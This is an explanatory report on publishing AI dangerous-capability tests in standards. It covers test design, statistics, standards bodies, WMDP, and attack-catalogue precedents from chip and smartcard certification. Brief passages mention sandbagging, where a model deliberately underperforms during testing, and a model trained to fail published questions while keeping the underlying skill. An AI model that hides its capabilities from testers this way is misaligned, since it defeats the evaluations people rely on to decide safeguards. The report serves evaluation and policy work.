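# Publishing chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber capability tests for AI in open consensus standards

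## What a dangerous-capability test contains and how standards are made

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether an AI model can carry out a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber attack, or help a person do so. AI developers and government institutes run these tests, mostly before a model's release, and use the results to decide what safeguards the model needs. Testers have largely built their own tests, so an outsider cannot easily compare one tester's scores with another's. A common written method would make scores easier to compare, but the method may itself be sensitive. For two laboratories to run the same test of whether a model can help someone develop or use a biological weapon, the shared document has to specify which steps are hard and what a correct answer looks like. Standards bodies ordinarily make their documents available to anyone who asks or pays.

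### The layers of a capability test

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published one account of current practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, in April 2025. The practices it covers involve more than a list of questions. A capability test has about ten layers, and a harmless example with invented details and numbers can illustrate them all. The example test has 100 items in which a model must work out what went wrong with a yeast culture.

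| Layer | What it contains | In the yeast test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who might do the harm, with what skills and equipment, and where they would get stuck | A home baker with no laboratory training wants a living culture and gives up when one fails |
| Capability measured | The particular skill under test | Finding out why a culture failed and how to replace or rescue it |
| Rules for writing items | Instructions to the people who write the questions | 25 items on each of four faults (temperature, contamination, lack of food, old yeast); one defensible cause per item; two microbiologists must agree on the answer |
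| Items | The questions or tasks | 100 short cases, such as dry yeast that went into sugared water at 60°C and shows no bubbles an hour later |
| Scoring guide | Correct answers and marking rules | One point for recognising that the heat killed the yeast and advising a fresh start in lukewarm water; none for advising more sugar |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, settings and effort used to draw out the model's best performance | Web search, one attempt per item, a fixed limit on reasoning, a version of the model that does not refuse |
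| Human baseline | How people do on the same items | Home bakers average 35 and yeast microbiologists 70, with web access and three hours |
| Statistics | How much the score could vary by chance | About 9 points either way |
| Threshold | The score that triggers a decision | 70, the microbiologists' average |
| Result | The score and what the tester concludes from it | 72 |

The other layers depend on the threat model. Developers work with specialists to decide how an attack might unfold and which steps would stop most people who tried it. The Frontier Model Forum calls such a step a bottleneck and gives the example of practical laboratory skill, which experts may believe holds back novices. A test aimed at the wrong bottleneck can make a model look safer than it is. If home bakers mostly fail because they buy dead yeast, a model that scores 10 out of 100 on troubleshooting could still help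 them a great deal by telling them where to buy live yeast.

The rules for writing items let a second laboratory write 100 new questions of roughly the same difficulty without seeing the first 100. Laboratories need new questions from time to time because the old ones may have appeared in a model's training data, or because models may improve until they all score near the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

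Elicitation can change a score substantially. The yeast model that scores 72 with web search might score 60 without it, and two laboratories that agreed on every item would then report different numbers for the same model. The techniques the Forum lists include systematic prompting, software that lets a model use tools, and more computing time for reasoning. Some developers also keep a version with fewer safety restrictions for testing only, because a refusal doesn't show what the model knows. Testers also have to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The effort to put into elicitation also depends on the threat model, since a well-funded group might remove a model's safeguards, while a lone amateur would rely on tricks that circulate online. Techniques keep improving after a model's release, so some developers treat a result as valid only for a limited time.

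A model's score is interpreted by comparing it with the human baseline, which also depends on test conditions. The Forum mentions time limits, incentives, access to outside resources and participants' expertise. Microbiologists with twenty minutes and no web access might average 50 on the yeast test instead of 70, which would make a model's 72 look much more impressive.

If a test marks each item right or wrong, and the 100 items are a random sample from all the items that the rules could produce, the standard error of a score p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.72 and n = 100 it is about 0.045, so the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or roughly 9 points. The model's score is 72, with an interval from 63 to 81. A second model that scores 64 on a separate set of 100 items is not clearly weaker, because the 8-point gap is smaller than the margin of about 13 points for a difference between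 two such scores.

Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how its interval is treated. A cautious rule counts the model as crossing when the top of the interval reaches 70, while a lenient rule requires the bottom to reach 70. The yeast model crosses under the cautious rule but not the lenient one. The Forum reports that developers may lean towards caution and send doubtful models for further testing, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an extra test. A standard that specified the test items but not the decision rule could still lead to opposite verdicts on the same answers.

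### How tests differ between fields

The yeast test is a question set, as are many chemical and biological tests. The Forum cites a set of virology troubleshooting questions that OpenAI used for its Deep Research system, with medical professionals as the baseline. It also lists a public benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has questions related to biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, but no nuclear ones. Nuclear tests can also use questions, but states keep much of the relevant knowledge secret by law, so there is less material for a public test.

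Other tests measure what people achieve. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of novices an AI model and another group only ordinary resources such as the internet, set both the same practical task, and compare their success. In a kitchen version of the yeast test, 60 home bakers would try to revive a real culture, half of them with the model. If 12 of the 30 with the model succeed and 6 of the 30 without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The 95% margin on that difference is about 23 points, so a study of this size could not rule out that the model made no difference. Larger studies cost a great deal, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers can run one for every model. A well-run study also removes some obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as getting materials or a place to work. Because rehearsing a whole attack would be illegal and unsafe, participants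 work on a harmless substitute.

Cyber tests can come closer to the real activity because testers can build their own targets. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately weak program and retrieve a hidden string of text, which software can check automatically. More demanding versions put the model in a simulated company network and record how far it gets from a first foothold to its goal. These tests still have the ten layers, with machines as the items and a list of stages reached as the scoring guide.

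### Information hazard

Some layers of the yeast test, such as the formula for the margin of error, would not help an attacker whatever the test's subject. But if the test covered a dangerous pathogen instead of yeast, the scoring guide would become a troubleshooting manual with 100 worked cases, and the threat model would identify the step at which amateurs usually fail.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this kind of danger its usual name, "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined it as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information, so a wrong answer key would be a different kind of hazard. The word "may" makes the definition broad enough that a single sentence in a standard could count. Bostrom also sorted these hazards into types,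 including detailed data, general ideas and merely drawing attention to something already known.

The definition does not settle whether to publish. Bostrom said the paper would not estimate how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. A street map is an information hazard by this definition, since a burglar may use it. Calling a scoring guide an information hazard gives a reason for caution, but the size of the hazard and the value of publishing need separate arguments.

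### How a consensus standard comes about

A consensus standard is a document that interested parties agree on under a standards body's open procedure. Consensus means that no important group has a sustained objection on a point of substance, so it does not require unanimity. Most such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42. It belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and its members are national standards bodies. A project starts with a proposal, which the member countries vote on. In ISO (2026), a list of new proposals across all subjects for August 2026, votes typically run for twelve weeks, and projects have a development time of 18, 24 or 36 months. Experts from the national bodies then write drafts in a working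 group, and the committee sends comments that the editors have to resolve. At the enquiry stage, every national body votes on a complete draft, and many invite comments from the public in their own country. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO then publishes the text, sometimes after one more ballot.

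Many people see a draft standard before it is published. More than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts attended SC 42's April 2026 meeting, with the United States, the United Kingdom and China represented, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The general public cannot open SC 42's working documents, which require a user account, but ISO lists more than 70 other committees that can, including those for nuclear instrumentation and photography.

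The procedure is slow. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee's record of SC 42's meetings, shows that SC 42 agreed in April 2023 to put five new projects to a vote, on subjects such as human oversight and the robustness of neural networks. All five were still drafts in mid-2026, according to ISO's published work programme. Over the same three years, developers replaced many of their capability tests as models became too capable for them. A standard that contained the test items themselves would probably be out of date when published, which is a reason to standardise the layers that change more slowly, regardless of one's view on secrecy.

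A finished standard has two kinds of text. Normative text sets out what a user is required, advised or allowed to do when following the standard, and its requirements use the word "shall". Informative text gives explanations or background, and nobody has to comply with it. In a yeast standard, "The tester shall use 25 items from each fault group" would be normative, and a note on why there are four groups would be informative. An annex, which is a supplement at the back of the document, can be either kind, so the scoring guide could go in a normative annex and a few sample items in an informative one.

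A normative reference is a citation that makes all or part of another document a requirement of the standard. If the yeast standard stated that items shall meet the rules in document X, a laboratory would need document X to comply, even though none of its text appears in the standard. Committees routinely use normative references to avoid repetition. They can also use them to require something without printing it, though the openness rules of standards bodies limit this.

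Many standards cost money, but a standard on sale is still a public document for the purpose of information hazards. The price gives no protection, though people sometimes assume it does. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, links directly to an online shop for AI standards, which requires payment but does not check why the buyer wants the text. The fee funds the system that produces standards, and standards bodies sometimes waive it. At its April 2023 meeting, SC 42 supported a request to make its standard on AI terminology free.

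### Standards work on these tests in late 2026

Neither SC 42 nor its European counterpart lists a published or draft standard whose title or stated scope describes a test of chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber attack capability. This evidence is imperfect, because a draft could include such a test in an annex without mentioning it in its title or scope.

SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in development in July 2026, by Portail Qualité's count. Most cover subjects such as data quality, terminology and management systems. The 42119 series comes closest to capability testing. One published part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, gives an overview of testing AI systems. Part 7, still in draft, covers red teaming, in which testers act as attackers or misusers. According to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS),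 the guidance in Part 7 will be "technology-agnostic" and apply to all types of AI system. Part 7 entered the work programme in April 2025 and was at the same stage more than a year later.

Part 8 is a Singaporean proposal for testing generative AI, with methods that include benchmarks and red teaming. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks and contributes to the draft, says the draft's central question is what makes a benchmark useful. Parts 7 and 8 could shape how a laboratory plans and reports a capability test. Judging by their stated scope, the laboratory would still choose the threat model, the test items and the threshold.

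Another proposal, for a standard on evaluating large language models, has moved back a stage. Voting on it closed in December 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP 26200*, but in January 2026 ISS's *ISO/IEC PWI 26200* listed it as a preliminary item, the stage before a formal proposal. Its scope excludes proprietary models, and therefore most of the systems that developers worry about. ISO's list of proposals for August 2026 includes a standard for respirator filters with CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) in its title.

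The equivalent European committee is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC, two regional standards bodies, run jointly. In July 2026 it had 18 published documents and 35 in development. One draft is titled "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems", but it covers protecting AI systems against attack. The committee has no weapons-related tests because the European Commission requested standards on other subjects. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten, all for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, which are AI systems in sensitive uses. A separate part of the Act covers the general-purpose models that could help with a weapon. The *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation ETUC, notes that the Act places additional obligations on providers whose models present systemic risks.

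For those providers, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice in place of a standard. Hallensleben (2025), then chair of JTC 21, described the committee's standards in slides as "currently distinct" from the Code. JTC 21 also had little room for new subjects. In October 2025 its parent bodies adopted measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called exceptional, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

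It is less clear whether the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) or the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is developing a capability test. ETSI's main AI standard of 2025, TS 104 223, sets security requirements for AI models and systems, so it too is about defence. IEEE's best-known AI standards deal with ethics and transparency. None of these is a capability test, but either organisation could have one in early draft.

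In the project closest to this subject, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited participants in June 2026 to help write a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions the potential creation of advanced cybersecurity or biological threats among those risks. INCITS, an accredited information technology committee, will draft the framework as a full consensus standard, unlike NIST AI 800-2, which is the US government's own guidance on automated benchmark tests. A risk framework can require developers to test for biological or cyber capability without specifying how. If the INCITS experts decide to specify how, they will have to choose which of the ten layers to publish.

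## The case for publishing test methods in full

One option is to publish all ten layers. Anyone with access to the model could then repeat a laboratory's yeast test item by item, challenge the scoring guide and check the arithmetic behind the 72. Those who argue for this mostly write about AI testing in general, not about weapons, so their arguments are worth comparing with the attack-related tests and catalogues that are already public.

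### What outsiders do with a published test

Scoring guides contain mistakes, and outsiders find some of them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in response to its request for views on draft testing guidance, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models that tested how reliably AI agents behave. One of the benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and some of its answer keys were wrong. Agents that were confident and correct looked overconfident when the answer key marked them wrong. The researchers corrected for this by keeping only tasks with verified answers, which nobody could have done from the headline scores alone. Almost every agent then scored better on predicting its own success.

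Publication also lets people re-examine old results. SWE-bench, a public benchmark of software repairs, keeps logs of the runs behind its leaderboard. NIST recounts that after testers discovered that agents could find answers in a project's version history, outsiders went back to the logs to assess how much the loophole had affected the rankings. Researchers at Princeton University want evaluators to release transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, and call this "a prerequisite for meaningful safety and compliance evaluation". But if a model passes a weapons-test item about a dangerous pathogen, the transcript contains a correct answer, and once it is released, keeping the scoring guide secret no longer protects much.

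Supporters of openness also want to hold testers to account, including governments. The US government's testing centre, part of NIST, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until it was renamed in autumn 2026. Its remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes running unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, assessing rival countries' systems and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI [super intelligence] standards". In 2026 the centre assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. A foreign developer that thinks such an assessment is unfair can't say where it went wrong without seeing the method. Canada's government asks for less than full publication in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which says evaluators should share enough about how they ran a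 test for others to interpret the results accurately.

New evaluators benefit most from open tests because they have no archive of tests of their own. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators. It covers automated tests, which new evaluators will probably run first, and assumes that they will use existing tests instead of writing their own. Most start by surveying public benchmarks, some of which are included in free testing software. Evaluators should then inspect the test items by hand where possible, which they can do only if someone has published the items or given them access.

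### What NIST has put in writing

NIST AI 800-2 is a draft guide to automated benchmarks, in which software runs the test and grades the answers. CAISI released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments for 60 days. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide's three parts follow the order of the work.

Evaluators first write down what they want to measure and why, then choose a benchmark that measures it. Next they design a protocol that sets details such as the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts at each item. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, singled out internet access as especially consequential, because a model with a search engine may look up the answers. After running and debugging the test, evaluators report the uncertainty in the score, share details and data, and limit their claims to what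 the benchmark covers. The NIST draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

In the yeast test, a laboratory would follow this guidance when describing the capability measured, documenting elicitation and reporting its statistics. As with SC 42's drafts, the laboratory would still choose the threat model, the test items and the threshold. NIST could therefore publish 800-2 without much risk, and its decision to do so is little evidence about whether a complete biological test could be equally open.

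The 800-2 draft does not appear to be final, since the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its July guide on 800-2 and still linked to the initial public draft. Meanwhile, NIST has moved on to uplift studies. With *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it opened a draft, SP 2400-801, for comment from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027. Guidance on choosing a practical task for novices would come closer to addressing which steps in an attack are hard.

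A companion publication, NIST AI 800-3, covers statistics. NIST's February 2026 summary, *New Report*, distinguishes two quantities that a single percentage can hide. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the test's fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions that the set could have come from.

The yeast test shows why the difference matters. Suppose the model always gets 60 of the 100 items right, always gets 16 wrong, and answers the other 24 correctly half the time. Its expected score is 60 + 12 = 72. If a laboratory runs those same items once each, chance affects only the 24 unstable items. The standard error is √(24 × 0.25)/100, or about 0.024, and the 95% margin is about 5 points. To estimate how the model would do on yeast problems in general, the laboratory must also allow for chance in the choice of items, which gives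 the earlier margin of about 9 points. Ten runs per item cut the first margin to about 1.5 points but the second only to about 7.5, because repetition doesn't add new questions.

Full publication lets two laboratories compare models on the same 100 items, which is more precise than each writing its own, but the comparison applies only to those items. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can help with a weapon needs a measure of generalised accuracy rather than accuracy on one set of questions.

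NIST AI 800-3 also demonstrates the generalised linear mixed model, a method that other fields use routinely. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. A model with ability 1 has about a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method estimates abilities and difficulties together from many models' answers. It often gives narrower margins of error than a simple average, but it requires more assumptions. NIST tried it on 22 models and three public benchmarks. On one of them, a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to those the question writers had assigned. Unexpectedly hard or easy questions may be faulty, so the estimates help evaluators find errors. The calculation needs each model's result on each question but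 not the wording, so evaluators could do some of this checking even if the questions stayed private.

### What commenters found missing

When NIST asked commenters which practices the draft lacked, the researchers at Princeton University answered that it did not cover measuring reliability. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may fail on the same 30% of tasks every time, so users can avoid them, or it may fail unpredictably on any task. Its accuracy score is the same in both cases. The researchers recommended running every task several times (they used five), deliberately varying the wording and the environment, and recording how confident the agent was. They also asked NIST to have evaluators report the worst outcomes alongside the average. This matters for dangerous capabilities because an attacker can try many times and needs only one good answer.

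Others wanted a wider scope. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) recommended evaluating behavioural safety as a separate subject and covering tests that support certification. It also pointed out that people without technical training, for instance in insurance, will rely on the results. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a group of civil rights organisations, praised the aim of reproducibility and suggested ways to expand the work.

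Open review did bring in people whom a closed committee might not have invited, but CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders can read them mainly where the commenters posted their own. Open review also improves general methods more readily than it improves tests of weapons capability. A statistician can spot a missing confidence interval in any field, but few people can tell whether a scoring guide on a pathogen is right, and many of them could review it under a confidentiality agreement.

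### A weapons-related test that its makers released

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark from March 2024, is the best-known attempt to make such a test fit for release. Its developers used threat models to write 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or leads up to it. They removed questions they judged too sensitive and checked the rest against US export controls. The benchmark is a proxy because it tests whether a model knows the surrounding science, on the assumption that a model with this knowledge probably knows some of the dangerous material too.

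Anyone could run WMDP, and many researchers did, because it was useful for more than scoring models. The same team released a method for making a model forget hazardous knowledge, and used the benchmark to show the effect. The method reduced the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 64% to 31% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, and lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by only about one point.

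WMDP quickly became less useful as a measure of danger. GPT-4 already scored 82% on the biology questions when the benchmark came out, and xAI's model card for Grok 4 reported a score in the high 80s in August 2025. Filtering the questions made it possible to publish the benchmark, but it also removed the harder and more specific ones that might still distinguish strong models. WMDP is good evidence that experts can publish a weapons-related test with some thought for safety, but weaker evidence that they can publish one good enough for deciding whether to release a model in 2026.

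### An open catalogue of attacks

Certifiers of computer chips have gone further. Under the PSA Certified scheme, approved laboratories test the security of chips for connected devices such as smart locks and meters. They examine the chip's root of trust, the small core of hardware and software on which the rest of the device's security depends. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) is a 60-page catalogue of attacks for the laboratories to consider at Levels 2, 3 and 4 of the scheme. Anyone may share it without restriction.

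Most entries describe an attack path, rate its difficulty and give examples of tests that a laboratory might run. The rating is the sum of points for time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge of the chip and the number of chips needed. Evaluators score each factor twice, once for working out the attack (identification) and once for repeating it on another device (exploitation). To pass, a Level 2 chip must resist every attack rated up to 15 points, a Level 3 chip up to 20 and a Level 4 chip up to 24.

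Three of the worked ratings concern an attacker who disturbs a chip's power supply or clock so that it skips a security check at start-up:

| Version of the attack | Identification | Exploitation | Total | Levels that must resist it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disturbance exposes a secret shared by all devices of that type | 11 | 2 | 13 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| The attacker must repeat the disturbance on each device | 11 | 9 | 20 | 3 and 4 |
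| Each device needs two disturbances | 11 | 12 | 23 | 4 only |

The last row contains an error that any careful reader can find. The rating allows up to a week for exploitation and gives it six points, but the catalogue's points table gives four points for a week and six for a month. Either the time or the score is wrong. If the week is right, the total should be 21, but the verdict stays the same because both totals fall between 20 and 24. A two-point error could easily change the verdict on an attack nearer the boundary, and a laboratory working from a secret catalogue would have fewer people to notice it.

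One stated purpose of the catalogue is to make test results comparable. GlobalPlatform expects schemes to accept each other's results more readily if laboratories work from the same document, and chip designers can use it to build in defences. But the attacks it lists are only examples, each laboratory chooses the exact tests after its own risk analysis, and the disturbance entries omit the settings needed to defeat a particular product. The points table comes from the smartcard industry, which keeps its own detailed attack catalogue confidential.

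The split between identification and exploitation also roughly shows how much a complete recipe would help an attacker. In the first row, someone with the recipe could skip the work that accounts for 11 of the 13 points. In the second row, 9 of the 20 points would remain, because attacking each device takes skill and special equipment. The same reasoning could apply to AI capability tests, where publishing a step is safer if the step stays hard after someone has explained it.

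The precedent fits cyber tests better than biological ones. A chip maker who reads about an attack can design the next chip to withstand it, and a software company can issue a patch. Defenders can fix much less after reading how to overcome a bottleneck in making a pathogen.

### How published items distort scores

Full publication also has a problem unrelated to attackers, which testers call contamination. Models are trained on huge collections of text from the internet, which can include published test items and their answers. A model may then reproduce an answer from its training data that it could not have worked out. According to tianpan.co's *The Watermark Your Eval Set Still Needed* (2026), a post on a personal blog, about a quarter of HumanEval, a public programming benchmark, appeared in GPT-4's training data. That figure is second-hand, but official evaluators also take contamination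 seriously.

Suppose a yeast model can solve 60% of items it hasn't seen, and 30 of the test's 100 items have leaked into its training data. If it answers all 30 from memory and 60% of the rest by skill, it scores 30 + 42 = 72 instead of 60, which puts it above the microbiologists' average of 70. Web access during the test can raise a model's score in the same way, even if nothing leaked into training. NIST found models using the internet to get walkthroughs and answers for capture-the-flag challenges.

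Inflated scores make the developer look good on most benchmarks, but on a dangerous-capability test they make the model look more dangerous, so an accidental leak of test items into the training data leads to a false alarm. This possibility lets a developer who doesn't want to add safeguards blame any high score on contamination. A developer could train a model to fail or refuse the published questions while leaving the underlying skill in place, so a low score on a fully public test is weak reassurance unless the tester has other evidence. Someone could also use the published answers to train a model for harm.

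The simplest reply from supporters of publication is that testers can write new questions for each round from the published rules. Those questions have to stay secret until the round is over. They may also be harder or easier than the previous set, and the GPQA-Diamond result suggests that question writers are poor judges of how hard a model will find their questions.

A held-out set keeps part of the test private for longer. Scale AI used one for DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISI and announced in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 expert-written questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. Scale published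 these findings but held out the data because, its policy head Max Fenkell told FedScoop, models overfit to widely distributed tests. NIST's *AITE FAQ* describes a similar restriction in a NIST programme, where developers volunteer their models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment.

Publishing some test items and withholding others helps testers detect contamination. If a model scores 84 on 100 public yeast items and 66 on 100 private ones, the 18-point gap exceeds the margin of error of about 12 points, and contamination is a likely cause. This holds only if the two sets are equally hard, and outsiders have to trust the tester on that. NIST suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks, which gives outsiders some of the benefit of publication and preserves the held-out set.

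A third method publishes every item but still tries to withhold them from AI models. The publisher releases the items with a marker string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any file that contains it. Testers can also ask a finished model to complete the code, and if it can, it was almost certainly trained on the file. The method depends on developers' cooperation. An early version of GPT-4 had memorised several tasks from BIG-bench, a public benchmark that carried such a code, according to tianpan.co. A question also loses its protection when someone copies it to another site without the code, so a model's failure to complete the code doesn't prove that its training data was free of test items.

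Under all of these replies, live test items would not be published in full, for reasons of measurement alone. A standards body could still publish everything else immediately and release the items when it retires them. That is a good compromise for an ordinary benchmark, because a retired question no longer affects anyone's score, but a worked answer about a pathogen would be just as useful to an attacker after it was retired.

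## The case for a public standard with a restricted annex

A restricted annex would keep those worked answers from the public while they remain dangerous. The standards body would publish how to build, run and mark a test, but give the sensitive content only to approved testers. Anyone could check the yeast test's statistics or argue that 70 is the wrong threshold, but only approved laboratories would read the 100 items and the scoring guide. Smartcard certification has for years combined a public method with a confidential catalogue of attacks. Biologists tried a similar division without success in 2012 and with more success in 2025.

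### How smartcard testers divide the material

Smartcards, such as bank cards and electronic passports, are evaluated for security under the Common Criteria, an international framework for assessing IT products. A laboratory attacks the card, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Certificates from different laboratories are comparable only if the laboratories agree on how hard an attack is. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which is public, sets out the industry's shared method for rating attacks. The attacks are in a separate catalogue, *JIL Attack Methods for Smartcards*, which is confidential to a group of laboratories, vendors and government agencies.

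The European Union adopted the rating method for its own certification scheme, the EUCC. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the EU version, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), for free. It outlines nine classes of attack, such as disturbing a chip so that it makes errors, or working out a secret key from the chip's power consumption. It explains what an attacker could gain, but refers readers to the certification bodies for detailed descriptions and example ratings. A laboratory has to consider every class on the public list and agree with the certification body on which attacks to carry out.

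### A worked rating

The laboratory starts the rating with an attack that breaks the card. It describes the whole attack, which may have several steps, and divides the effort into identification and exploitation, as in the PSA scheme. Identification ends with a script of step-by-step instructions. The method assumes that a different attacker then uses the script to carry out the exploitation. ENISA admits that this worst case is not always realistic, because rival criminal groups may not share what they know.

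The example below uses ENISA's point values for an attack with invented inputs.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than a month | 3 | Less than a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Inside knowledge of the card | Documents shared under a non-disclosure agreement | 2 | None beyond the script | 0 |
| Cards needed | 10 to 29 | 1 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
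| Equipment | Specialised (€10,000 to €200,000) | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 14 | | 10 |

The attack scores 14 + 10 = 24. ENISA uses the total to rate the kind of attacker that the card can resist: no rating up to 15 points, "basic" from 16 to 20, "enhanced-basic" from 21 to 24, "moderate" from 25 to 30, and "high" from 31. On this attack, the card reaches "enhanced-basic". The easiest attack determines a card's level, so a card that claims resistance to "high" attackers must have no workable attack that scores below 31.

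Publishing the point values reveals little, since knowing that expertise is worth five points doesn't help a thief. But two laboratories using the public table could still disagree. If one of them decided that repeating the attack also takes an expert, the exploitation score would rise by two points and the card's rating would move up to moderate. The confidential example ratings help by showing how others scored a similar attack. A restricted annex for AI tests would need similar material, such as model answers that experienced markers have already graded.

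The card's developer can challenge the points before certification, and if the developer and the laboratory can't agree, the certification body decides. Ratings also fall as knowledge of an attack spreads. A laboratory counts the time and expertise that went into inventing a new attack only until a date that the certification body sets. After that, the technique counts as established, and the same attack earns fewer points.

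The rule for special samples would also transfer well to AI. Laboratories sometimes test with samples that an ordinary attacker couldn't buy, such as a card that runs the laboratory's own test software. They then calculate the rating twice, once by estimating the effort an attacker would need without the sample, and once by taking the laboratory's own effort and adding as many as nine points for how closely the developer guards the sample. The lower total usually stands. AI testers have a similar problem when a developer lends them a version of a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, because an attacker would first have to get past the safeguards. A public standard could require testers to report the score with and without safeguards, and leave any method of defeating the safeguards to the annex.

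### Who may read the confidential part

Under EU law, a laboratory that tests products for the "high" assurance level needs both accreditation, which covers its general competence, and authorisation from the national cybersecurity authority. ENISA says authorisation includes assessing whether a laboratory or certification body can protect sensitive data.

The public document also grades how well a card's developer guards its own secrets, because a well-guarded secret makes an attack harder. The grades could serve for a restricted annex too:

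| Grade | Who may have the information | Points in identification |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | 0 |
| Restricted | Other organisations that sign a non-disclosure agreement | 2 |
| Sensitive | Separate teams inside the developer, and outsiders with a specific contract and a need to know | 4 |
| Critical | As for sensitive, but with stronger physical protection and systems that detect intruders | 6 |
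| Critical+ | A few individuals, with outside reviewers normally reading it on the developer's premises | 9 |

ENISA distinguishes between distributing information, after which the owner can't control its use, and giving access to information the owner still controls. An annex could do the same by letting a laboratory keep its own copy of the rules for writing test items but read the scoring guide only in a supervised room.

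The EUCC changed who is in charge more than it changed the method. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's text, an expert group, the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup, harmonises the date at which a new attack counts as established. The EU text moves that job into the EUCC scheme. It also changes "guidance" on the workload, about three person-months for a new chip, to "requirements". A group of national authorities endorses each version, and the European Commission can then make it legally binding, as it did with the first in January 2024. ENISA published the second version before the Commission had made it binding. The point about authorisation and sensitive data came from the national authorities' comments on an earlier draft.

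The public text never included the detailed attack descriptions, so binding EU rules can depend on supporting material that the public can't read. Because these rules are regulation rather than a consensus standard, they don't show whether the openness rules of standards bodies would allow the same arrangement.

### Two influenza papers in 2011 and 2012

Members of the smartcard group had shared a commercial interest for decades. Biologists had no such group in autumn 2011, when the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both described modified viruses that could spread between ferrets, which researchers use to study how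 influenza might spread between people.

The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work, but it had no legal power to insist (*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The government promised a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need, according to official statements collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Both journals agreed to redact on that condition, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp 2012) reports that *Science* asked for a "written, transparent plan" that covered all responsible scientists who requested the details.

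The plan was never produced. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They discussed who should qualify for access, which organisation should decide, and how to send the details safely to laboratories around the world. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough to meet public health laboratories' urgent need for the findings. Some also argued that redaction would achieve little, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group called redaction "not viable" for these two papers but said that a system for restricted access might be needed in future.

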